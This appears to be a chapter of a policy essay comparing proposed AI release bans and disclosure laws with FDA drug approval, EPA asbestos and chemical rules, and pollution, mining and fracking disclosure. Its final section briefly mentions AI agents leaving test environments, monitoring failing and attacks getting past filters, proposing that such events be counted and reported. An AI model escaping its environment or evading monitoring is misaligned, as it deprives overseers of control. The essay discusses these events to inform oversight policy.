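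It is harder to tell whether the amendments made drugs safer. Peltzman's article did not cover safety, but Seidman reports that Peltzman's longer study found no significant safety benefit so far. It also found no extraordinary medical advance that the law had blocked or delayed. Such a study can easily miss the value of preventing rare disasters, since a single disaster like thalidomide would change the result. A study of an AI release ban would have the same problem.

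### Slow reviews and rushed ones

An agency that must approve every product has reason to be too cautious. If it approves a dangerous drug, the victims are visible, but few people learn that a drug it delayed might have helped them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find one congressional hearing about a failure to approve a drug. One sceptical official helped keep every new heart and circulation drug off the market between 1968 and 1972.

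In 1973 the FDA told the Senate that Americans were not missing any valuable drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell then compared the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States and concluded that the American delay in approving drugs had done more harm than good. An FDA director retracted the claim the following year, and Wardell acknowledged that the agency's reviews had improved.

In 1992, Congress tried to speed up drug approval by charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers and giving the FDA 12 months, later reduced to 10, to decide on most applications. In a study described in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that approvals bunched up in the two months before the deadline. They also found that companies were three times as likely to withdraw those drugs later as drugs approved at other times.

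The FDA disputed the finding. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Carpenter's team rechecked its numbers and stood by them.

Faster approval may still have been worthwhile overall. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. A faster system can help patients on average even if reviewers make worse decisions just before a deadline.

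A deadline also works only if the regulator has enough staff to meet it and faces some consequence for missing it. Mulligan (2021) notes in *Peltzman Revisited* that Congress required the FDA to decide on generic drugs (copies of drugs whose patents have expired) within 180 days but provided no way to enforce the limit. By 2015 the median approval took 42 months.

### An FDA for AI

Carpenter has since considered whether this system would suit frontier models. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell study "approval regulation", which sets minimum standards for experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of drug approval would fit AI badly, for four reasons:

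- **The product is hard to define.** A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer can update a model, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** Reviewers may be unable to list everything that could go wrong, let alone estimate how likely it is.
- **The risks can spread.** A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, whereas a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it.
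- **Many companies share the work.** One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may sell the finished product.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI. But it also lists several preparatory steps that governments should seriously pursue before requiring approval. The two papers therefore disagree more about the eventual goal than about the first steps.

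*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could move gradually from requiring reports to blocking risky releases. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs and share their own test results. Independent bodies would then test the models, and regulators could eventually refuse to authorise a risky release until the developer had added safeguards or retrained the model. Developers might also need permission before starting the most dangerous training runs, as scientists do for some high-risk biological experiments.

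Belfield would decide which models need this scrutiny by the computing power used to build them. This makes the product easier to define and spares most companies, but Belfield acknowledges the plan would be much less convincing if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

Slow reviews are a bigger problem for AI than for drugs, because a good drug may stay useful for decades, while a new model can be outdated within months. OpenAI planned a month or two between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. A ten-month review, the FDA's standard target, would have lasted several times as long. If each month of delay cost the developer $100 million in profit, as in the earlier example, such a review would cost it $1 billion.

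Mulligan points out that people turn to unproven treatments outside the FDA's control while they wait for an approved one. Similarly, businesses waiting for a model to be approved might download one from a country with no approval requirement, and that model might have weaker safeguards.

Approval has one clear advantage over a release ban that developers apply themselves, which is that a developer can't avoid a bad result by skipping the test, because it can't sell an untested model. The FDA says the 1962 amendments led many drug companies to set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time.

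### Chemicals and "unreasonable risk"

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict or ban a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, the same standard the AI release bans use. The law also required the EPA to weigh the economic consequences and choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection.

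In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA used this power to ban almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral whose dust can cause lung cancer. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, though it accepted that asbestos was toxic. It held that the EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing. The agency should also have considered milder measures, such as warning labels, and shown why each was inadequate. The court also found that the EPA had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes. Car brakes without asbestos, for example, might work less well and cause more crashes.

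The judges examined the costs product by product, and some were much worse than the average. For asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings, the EPA would have imposed $200 million to $300 million in costs to save about seven lives, fewer than the court said toothpicks would take over the same period.

The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power until 2019. The words "unreasonable risk" were part of the reason, but the duty to rule out every milder option also made the agency's task much harder. Neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act contained such a duty, though a judge deciding whether to order a model off the market would probably still ask whether a better filter would be enough.

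Another part of the ruling is more worrying for AI. The EPA argued that the ban would also have benefits it could not quantify. The court replied that such benefits could decide a close case but could not outweigh large, known costs. Most of the benefit of stopping a dangerous AI model would also be unquantifiable, because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a catastrophe.

Congress amended the law in 2016. The EPA must now ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. It considers costs only when it chooses how to restrict the chemical, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

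A release ban could copy this two-step approach. A judge would first decide, ignoring costs, whether the model was too dangerous, and then weigh the developer's losses when choosing whether to require a better filter or a withdrawal. The judge would still need to know how much risk is too much. For workers exposed to a chemical that causes cancer, the EPA often uses a benchmark of one extra case per 10,000 people. It can estimate that risk from studies of animals and workers exposed to known doses, but AI developers have nothing similar.

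The change for new chemicals was much like the one Congress had made for drugs in 1962. Under the original law, a company notified the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and could normally go ahead if the agency did nothing. The notice did not have to include safety test results. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included any. To require tests, the EPA usually needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to get without the tests.

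Since 2016 a company has had to wait for the EPA's decision before making a new chemical. If the agency has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical or require tests, so a company can no longer benefit from providing no data. The rule has also caused delays, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA usually missed its 90-day deadline.

A fixed limit can avoid arguments about what is reasonable but be too rigid. FDA's *Part III* describes the Delaney Clause, a 1958 rule that banned any food additive that caused cancer. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, and scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people. An AI law that banned every model above a certain test score could similarly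 ban harmless models if the test turned out to measure the wrong thing.

### When publishing harm reduced it

A 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The law sets no limit on these releases and, like SB 53, relies on people to act on the information.

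The EPA published the first figures from its Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

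Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s, but part of that fall may not have been real. Factories could estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. They also didn't have to report a chemical if they used less than a certain amount, so a small cut in use could remove all of a factory's emissions of that chemical from the figures. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the air had not always improved as much as the reports suggested. Stricter pollution laws also took effect during the 1990s, so the inventory can't be credited with all of the real cuts.

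Evidence from mining is stronger. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required companies listed with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law only added them to reports that investors read. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. Mine operators report their own injuries and might have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations, and those fell too.

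Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023) studied fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground to release oil and gas. Many states began to require operators to disclose their wells and the chemicals they used. Fracking wastewater is very salty, so the researchers measured salt in nearby rivers and streams. Concentrations fell by 9 to 14% after the rules took effect. Operators spilled less and used fewer hazardous chemicals, apparently because disclosure helped local campaigners put pressure on them. The rules worked even though operators could withhold the names of some chemicals as trade secrets.

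These improvements are worthwhile but modest for a danger that could kill millions of people. In the earlier example, the early release had an expected loss of $1 billion. If disclosure cut that loss by 13%, as it did mining injuries, $870 million would remain.

### Who reads the reports

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. Legislators like them because they seem cheap and offend few people. But a disclosure helps only if the legislature requires the right information, the company presents it clearly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Mortgage papers, medical consent forms and privacy policies often fail at several of these steps. Each new form also leaves people with less attention for the others.

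Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies less strongly to SB 53 than to a privacy policy, because their main examples involve ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions. Disclosures under the pollution and mining laws had more expert readers, such as investors, journalists and campaigners, who could compare companies and put pressure on the worst. SB 53 is closer to those laws in this respect. Few customers will read a safety framework, but the Midas Project read OpenAI's and, within days of a release, accused the company of breaking it.

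The information itself is a bigger weakness of the AI laws.

| | Pollution, mining and fracking laws | SB 53's transparency reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Happens every year | A catastrophe that may never have happened before |
| What companies report | Mostly amounts, chemicals, citations and injuries | Summaries of risk assessments |
| Comparing companies | Fairly easy | Hard, because each developer chooses its own tests |
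| Outside checks | Air and water monitors, mine inspectors | A few evaluators, usually with the developer's permission |
| Learning from results | Readers can see whether the numbers improve | A year without a catastrophe proves little |

An investor who sees that one mine has twice as many injuries as another can sell shares in the first, but can do much less with two developers' statements that their risks are "low". If a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is a thousand times too low, many years may pass before anyone finds out.

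Legislators can still act before a disaster happens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that evidence can include theory, simulations and comparisons with earlier technologies, and points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm. It also describes how policymakers largely missed a warning in 1988, when a student's program spread out of control and infected 5 to 10% of the computers on the internet within a day. They responded to individual incidents instead of the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to fix as the internet grew.

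Legislators could make AI reports more like mining records by requiring every developer to count the same events, such as when an agent leaves its test environment, monitoring fails, or an attack gets past a filter in a standard test. Outside inspectors could check the counts, and companies could publish them in their financial reports, which investors already read.

Such counts would be most useful for loss of control, which already happens often enough to count. They would be less useful for biological weapons, because the first successful attack might itself be catastrophic.
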